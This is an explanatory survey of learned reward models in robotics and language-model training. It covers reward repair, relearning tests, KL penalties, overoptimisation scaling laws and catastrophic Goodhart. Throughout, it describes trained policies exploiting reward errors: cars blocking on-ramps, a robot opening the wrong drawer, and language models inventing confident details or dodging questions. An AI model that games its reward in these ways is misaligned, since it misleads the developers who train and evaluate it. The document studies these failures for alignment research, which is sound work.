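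McKinney and colleagues, who presented these results at a workshop, caution that the preferences were synthetic, the environments were small, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is almost linear in the network's inputs. They do not know whether the failures on Atari have the same cause, or whether ensembles and shorter sampler training would help in larger tasks. Still, the experiments show that a sampler's success is weak evidence about its reward, because relearners performed very differently even when their samplers performed equally well.

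### Repairing a handwritten reward

The HalfCheetah and gridworld rewards started from nothing, so comparisons had to supply all the information about the task. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start instead from a flawed reward that a designer has written by hand, called the proxy. A neural network learns a correction $g$, and the repaired reward is

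$$\hat R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Refit $g$ to all the preferences so far.

The comparisons in the second step target behaviour that the current reward overrates, because that is what the trained policy seeks out. The third step minimises

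$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction over a trajectory. The second term discourages changes to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. In pairs that it ranks wrongly, the third term discourages changes to the better trajectory, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one.

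Suppose the proxy gives 5 to a trajectory that exploits a loophole and 2 to a better one from the reference policy. Raising the 2 to 7 or lowering the 5 to 0 would give the same preference loss, since both put the better trajectory 2 points ahead. The third term favours lowering the 5. Raising the 2 would teach the next policy to copy the reference policy, which may be mediocre. This happened in a gridworld about watering tomatoes when the researchers removed the two extra terms.

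Three of their test environments are simulations of practical problems, each with a proxy that leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Control a fleet of self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | The cars block the on-ramp so that others can't merge |
| Give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | The policy sacrifices the patient's health |
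| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules continue when few people are infected |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, after the first round of preferences, no competing method significantly outperformed theirs in any environment. To test the repaired rewards for the fragility that McKinney and colleagues had described, they trained new policies on them with three random seeds. In all three tasks, the new policies performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

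They also trained the new policies for many more steps than they had used during the repair. Performance did not decline in traffic control and improved in pandemic control, but it eventually deteriorated in glucose control. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This may avoid the decline, but the glucose reward still contained errors that longer training could exploit.

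This retraining test is probably easier than the one in HalfCheetah. According to the paper's implementation details, policies for these three tasks start from the reference policy's parameters in every round of the repair. If the retrained policies also started there, they skipped the early stage of training, where the retrained HalfCheetah policies may have gone wrong. The retraining test did not include the tomato gridworld, where policies start from random parameters.

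The method itself may also explain some of the success. Each round trains a new policy on a fixed reward and then collects comparisons of the result, which is similar to a relearning test followed by a correction. A false reward is likely to show up before the repair ends if a new policy can reach it within the training budget, but unlikely to if it takes longer to find, which would fit the decline in glucose control.

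The repair also depends on an informative initial proxy. When the researchers replaced the proxy in the tomato gridworld with a random network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. The method can also stop too early, because the extra terms discourage further changes when the current policy beats the reference policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, even if a better policy exists. All the preferences came from a simulated rater, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments.

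### Separating reward errors from training failures

Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. object that a bad result may come from failed training. Comparing the relearner's learned return with the sampler's partly answers this objection. If the relearner has a higher learned return but a lower true return than the sampler, the learned reward is wrong. If both returns are lower, training failed to find behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward, although that reward may also have errors.

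A reward can rank everything correctly and still be hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly on a perfectly accurate reward model if its initial outputs all get nearly the same score. For example, a reward that gives beginners' attempts 0.001 or 0.002 and an expert's attempt 10 ranks them correctly but gives a beginner almost no signal.

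When the true reward is available, training a policy on it with the same algorithm and budget is a good control. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this control for a simulated robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The learned reward, Robometer, scores the robot's performance from camera images. The policies were not trained from scratch, because they started from a policy trained by supervised learning, but the reward stayed frozen throughout. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

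| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects edited back into place | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer would have seemed to work if judged only by the success rate. The control shows that the reward, not the training algorithm, caused the rise in wrong-drawer failures. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10.0% after training on true completion.

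By the usual measure of accuracy, Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. This figure is high because most failures make little progress and are easy to recognise. Against a wrong-drawer failure, a success scores higher only 54% of the time. Suppose ordinary failures score 0.1, and successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.5. Under the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.5$, successes would rise from 17% to 28% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while ordinary failures would become less common. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong block 20% of the time before training and 69% after, while the other two showed no such increase.

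### Retraining compared with a distance

Retraining tests a learned reward only in the environment, from the starting point and with the training budget that the researcher chooses, and the glucose result shows that a longer budget can change the conclusion. Computing a distance such as EPIC requires no policy training, but it does require the true reward or a good substitute.

Retraining and EPIC distance can also disagree. In the 10×10 gridworld, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but new policies trained on the learned reward got no worse. The growing errors presumably lay where they did not affect the best route. Conversely, the Mirage reward had a near-zero EPIC distance under narrow coverage, but every policy trained on it performed badly. The two methods agreed about the rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement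 learning, which had itself produced policies that performed well.

A sensible way to combine relearning with a distance measure is to train a few relearners first and include their transitions in the coverage distribution. If a false reward attracts a relearner, the transitions where it collects that reward will then count heavily in the distance. When the true reward is unknown, people can instead compare the relearners' behaviour with the sampler's, and their judgements also add comparisons that the original data lacked.

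## What optimisation does to a language model when its reward model is fragile

A language model usually trains against a frozen reward model, so an ordinary training run resembles the relearning tests in control tasks. But failure is less likely than in those tests, because the policy starts as a competent language model and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. How much the penalty helps depends on its weight, the size of the reward model's errors, and how often the reference model already writes responses that the reward model scores too highly.

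### How training finds an error

Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a single prompt, this gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the training objective for any policy $\pi$ as

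$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of 0.001 and, because of an error in the reward model, scores 5 points more than every other response. With $\beta=1$, its weight is $0.001\times e^5\approx0.148$ against 0.999 for everything else, so its probability rises to 13%. With $\beta=0.5$, its weight is about 22 and its probability 96%. Its probability passes 50% when $5/\beta$ exceeds $\ln 999\approx6.9$, that is, when $\beta$ is below about 0.72. Rarity is therefore weak protection, since at $\beta=0.5$ a response a thousand times rarer needs only about 3.5 more points of error to reach the same probability.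 *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that the effect of the reward model's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weight falls.

Developers can also apply a reward model without training, by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If the bad response has probability 0.001 per sample, it appears at least once in 1,000 samples with probability $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$. Whenever it appears, it has the highest score and is kept, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 5. But choosing the best of $n$ samples can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, while the KL-penalised optimum has no such limit.

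The formula gives the endpoint of ideal training. A real run learns only from responses the policy generates, and in a batch of 8 responses to one prompt, the bad response appears less than 1% of the time. But many flaws involve a general feature of responses, such as a confident tone or a long list, and the policy can learn these from any prompt. A run of 600 steps with 512 responses each would produce an equally rare flaw of this kind about 300 times.

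### True quality rises, then stalls or falls

Most reward models score most responses correctly, so optimisation helps at first. We can add good responses to the example, which make up 10% of the reference model's output and correctly score 3. The ordinary responses and the bad one are worth 0.

| Penalty weight | Good responses | Bad response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
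| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.9% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 66% | 5% | 2.21 | 1.97 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 13% | 2.98 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 35% | 3.65 | 1.91 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% | 4.94 | 0.10 |

The score rises in every row of the table while true quality peaks and then collapses, a pattern called overoptimisation. Overoptimisation can also lower true quality from the start, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows with two reward functions for the same five outputs. Both have a largest error of 0.9. When the first overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The second has its largest error on an output that is already common, and true reward falls immediately.

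The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for this purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. This "gold" model labelled comparisons, and the researchers used them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against those. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

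$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly and returns to the start at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality declined later. Larger policies gained less from the training but overoptimised about as much.

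Collecting new comparisons during training helps, with diminishing returns. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, the formula predicts an extra gain proportional to $\ln k$, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small policy and a larger gold model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but most variants gained little after the third, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best.

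Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. Moving the policy further than the data support adds risk without raising the limit.

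The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. The best achievable gain fitted the square root of $\ln M$ well, although $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The proof treats the qualities of different responses as independent, so comparisons give no information about uncompared responses, whereas real reward models do generalise to them, sometimes wrongly.

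### Two equally accurate reward models, two different failures

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies (1 to 2 billion parameters) against reward models built on the same two families. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The gold score was the average of two larger Skywork-V2 models' scores. The researchers then asked the trained policies factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

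| Policy | Reward model | Share of score gain without gold gain | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Details invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

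The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, and policies trained on it answered nearly everything. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained on it mostly explained how to look up the answer. Policies already fabricated in 83% to 95% of cases before training, so the growth in unanswered questions is more striking than the learned fabrication the paper stresses.

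Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that repeat a user's mistaken suggestion, but training did not make such answers more common. According to the formula for the optimum, training does not change the odds between a right and a wrong answer if both get the same score, so it amplifies an error only when the error favours the bad response.

The gold score levelled off in these runs, falling by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Gao and colleagues saw clear declines, but most of their runs had no KL penalty. In a separate exploratory run, loosening the penalty produced a larger drop. The gold score also comes from reward models, so it may miss errors that those models share with the smaller ones.

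More training data reduced the share of the score gain that had no matching gain in the gold score. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 responses, this share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those trained on 80,000. Language-model judges preferred policies trained on the ordinary reward model to their starting point 67% of the time. Two common remedies lowered this win rate, to 60% with a length penalty and 61% when training used the lower of two reward models' scores. Replacing the score with the gold score on a random fifth of responses and adding a small penalty for overrated ones raised the win rate from 67% to 71%.

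Overoptimisation doesn't happen in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on a language-model judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct, and compared the estimates with an answer key throughout. Across 25,600 responses, the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. The tasks had definite answers, which were probably easier to judge than open-ended writing.

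### When the KL penalty protects

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the penalty's effect in one language-model setup, again with a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best penalty weight raised it to 16.81. The researchers could find that weight because they could see the true reward, which developers usually can't. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like early stopping, in that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

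A small KL divergence is reassuring only if extreme errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Suppose a policy produces responses with an error of size $x$ a fraction $10/x$ of the time, which raises its average reward by about 10 points. The last two columns give the KL divergence this requires if the reference model's chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed).

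| Size of error | How often the policy uses it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the cost shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same. The policy is then almost identical to the reference model and no better in quality, yet its measured reward can be as high as one likes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The formula for the optimum also breaks down, because $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model and is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at any $\beta$. (A model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so in practice "heavy-tailed" describes the range of scores that responses actually reach.)

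Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The independence assumption is doubtful. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise would slow improvement but never reverse it, so some other kind of error must have caused the declines they measured. In the three-response example, quality collapses even though no error exceeds 5 points, because the error falls on a worthless response.

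Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for these two models, although 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about responses rarer than one in ten thousand.

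Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1$ over the trained policy's output. It rises more sharply when outputs that are rare under the reference policy become common under the trained one.

| Change in a response's probability | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| From 0.1% to 13% | 0.51 | 16.5 |

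The first change might come from preferring a good answer the model often writes, and the second comes from the bad response at $\beta=1$, but KL does not distinguish between them.

The case for $\chi^2$ rests on a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's output, and measure each policy's gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward on that output. Then

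$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the bracket is positive, the policy has truly improved. In the language-model test, the $\chi^2$ penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The choice of penalty therefore hardly mattered in that test, although using one clearly did.

The choice of what to penalise may matter more for agents that act over many steps, because small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. In an insulin-dosing simulation, a KL penalty on action choices left the policy with a true reward of −73,400, no better than the −72,600 it started with. A KL penalty on the situations and actions the policy reached raised the true reward to −48,900. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the same distinction to arise for language models that use tools or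 hold long conversations.

### What predicts the quality of the trained policy

Wang and colleagues' two reward models had the same ranking accuracy but produced opposite habits, so accuracy could not have predicted the difference. In the three-response example, the reward model correctly orders 99.9% of pairs of unequal quality drawn from the reference model. It makes mistakes only on pairs of a good response and the bad one, which are very rare before training.

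Studies that compare many reward models mostly find a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the trained policies' performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) instead reports that accuracy on its harder benchmark correlates highly with downstream performance. How developers use the reward model may explain part of the conflict. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for choosing among samples, but not always for reinforcement learning.

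This is because reinforcement learning is slow when a policy's likely responses all get similar scores. The paper proves a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement. This limit scales as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes it ten times longer.

The study trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on six reward models, with their scores put on a common scale. It then correlated several measures with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

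| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with true gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores on the policy's responses | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures are largely due to one of the six reward models, which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but have little variance. Variance alone does not reliably indicate quality either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the most widely spread scores raised that model's score fastest, but true reward rose less because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for all of them.

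*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why some ranking errors do no harm. If a reward model wrongly scores a response below the policy's current average, training doesn't shift probability towards that response, so the error rarely matters unless the response was the best available. An error can even help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre response that the policy is much more likely to produce is worth 0.8, and the rest are worth −1. Training on these true values can stall for a long time on the mediocre response, while a reward model that wrongly gives it −1 leads the policy directly to the best one.

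They used this analysis to build a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes on low-scoring responses, and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Still, no version's correlation with that gain reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

Generative reward models write out reasons before a verdict, and checking those reasons as well as the verdict seems to better predict how well the trained policy performs. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between verdict accuracy and policy performance on three benchmarks. With a stricter score that also requires sound reasoning, the correlation reached 0.95 on one of them. Several of the reward models compared were the paper's own, trained to reason soundly, so the result needs to be tested on independent models.

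The survey *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's worst cases, predict policies better than average performance does. This fits the strong correlation that *Reward Auditor* found between a reward model's sensitivity to edits and the harm from training with edited text, though it tested only ten models. No benchmark score yet replaces a short trial run in which people, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, assess the trained policy's responses.

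### Why distances are hard to apply to language models

An EPIC-like distance for text is simple to define. It removes each prompt's offset, then correlates the two reward models' remaining scores over a set of responses. Researchers have seldom tried anything like it. Wolf and colleagues standardise their reward models' scores, so that equivalent rewards match, and compare them with the gold model's using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the comparison covers only the distributions of scores, it can miss errors on individual responses, because two reward models that rank responses in opposite orders may have identical distributions.

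The closest use of EPIC itself is in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which scores images from control tasks by how well they match a written goal. The true reward in these tasks is known because it depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal. For open-ended text, people compare responses rather than give each one a true score, and a larger reward model is an imperfect substitute for that score. Wang and colleagues' two gold models correlate at 0.925, which EPIC's formula converts to a distance of 0.19. A learned reward model about 0.19 from one gold model could therefore be no worse than the other.

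Coverage is a greater obstacle, because nobody can sample the trained policy's responses before training. In the three-response example, the distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.09 on the reference model's responses. On the responses of the policy trained with $\beta=0.25$, it is 1.0, the maximum, because nearly all of them are either good responses scoring 3 or the bad one scoring 5. The distance could still be useful if developers recomputed it on the policy's latest responses during training.

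STARC's guarantee covers every policy only if the calculation includes every possible response, which is impractical for text. Shang and colleagues add that such distances don't account for how policies learn, and that a reward can rank all policies correctly but train a policy slowly, or rank some wrongly but train one well.

### Where developers still use learned reward models

In 2026, the type of reward used in training depends roughly on whether a task has checkable answers. Shang and colleagues describe learned reward models as the standard way to train on human preferences, and rule-based rewards as common for mathematics, code and precise instructions. According to Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 goes through preference optimisation before a final stage that uses checkable rewards and no reward model. Across OLMo 3 and two earlier open model series, the share of responses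 with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in the preference stage and stayed flat in the final stage.

Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same rise-and-fall formula as reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the problem in all the main ways of optimising for preferences.

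Automatic checks also make errors. A mathematics checker usually looks only at the final answer and may misread its format, and unit tests cover only some of what a program should do. Even a correct check can be a poor training signal. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints at once, where one constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one was much easier, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both.
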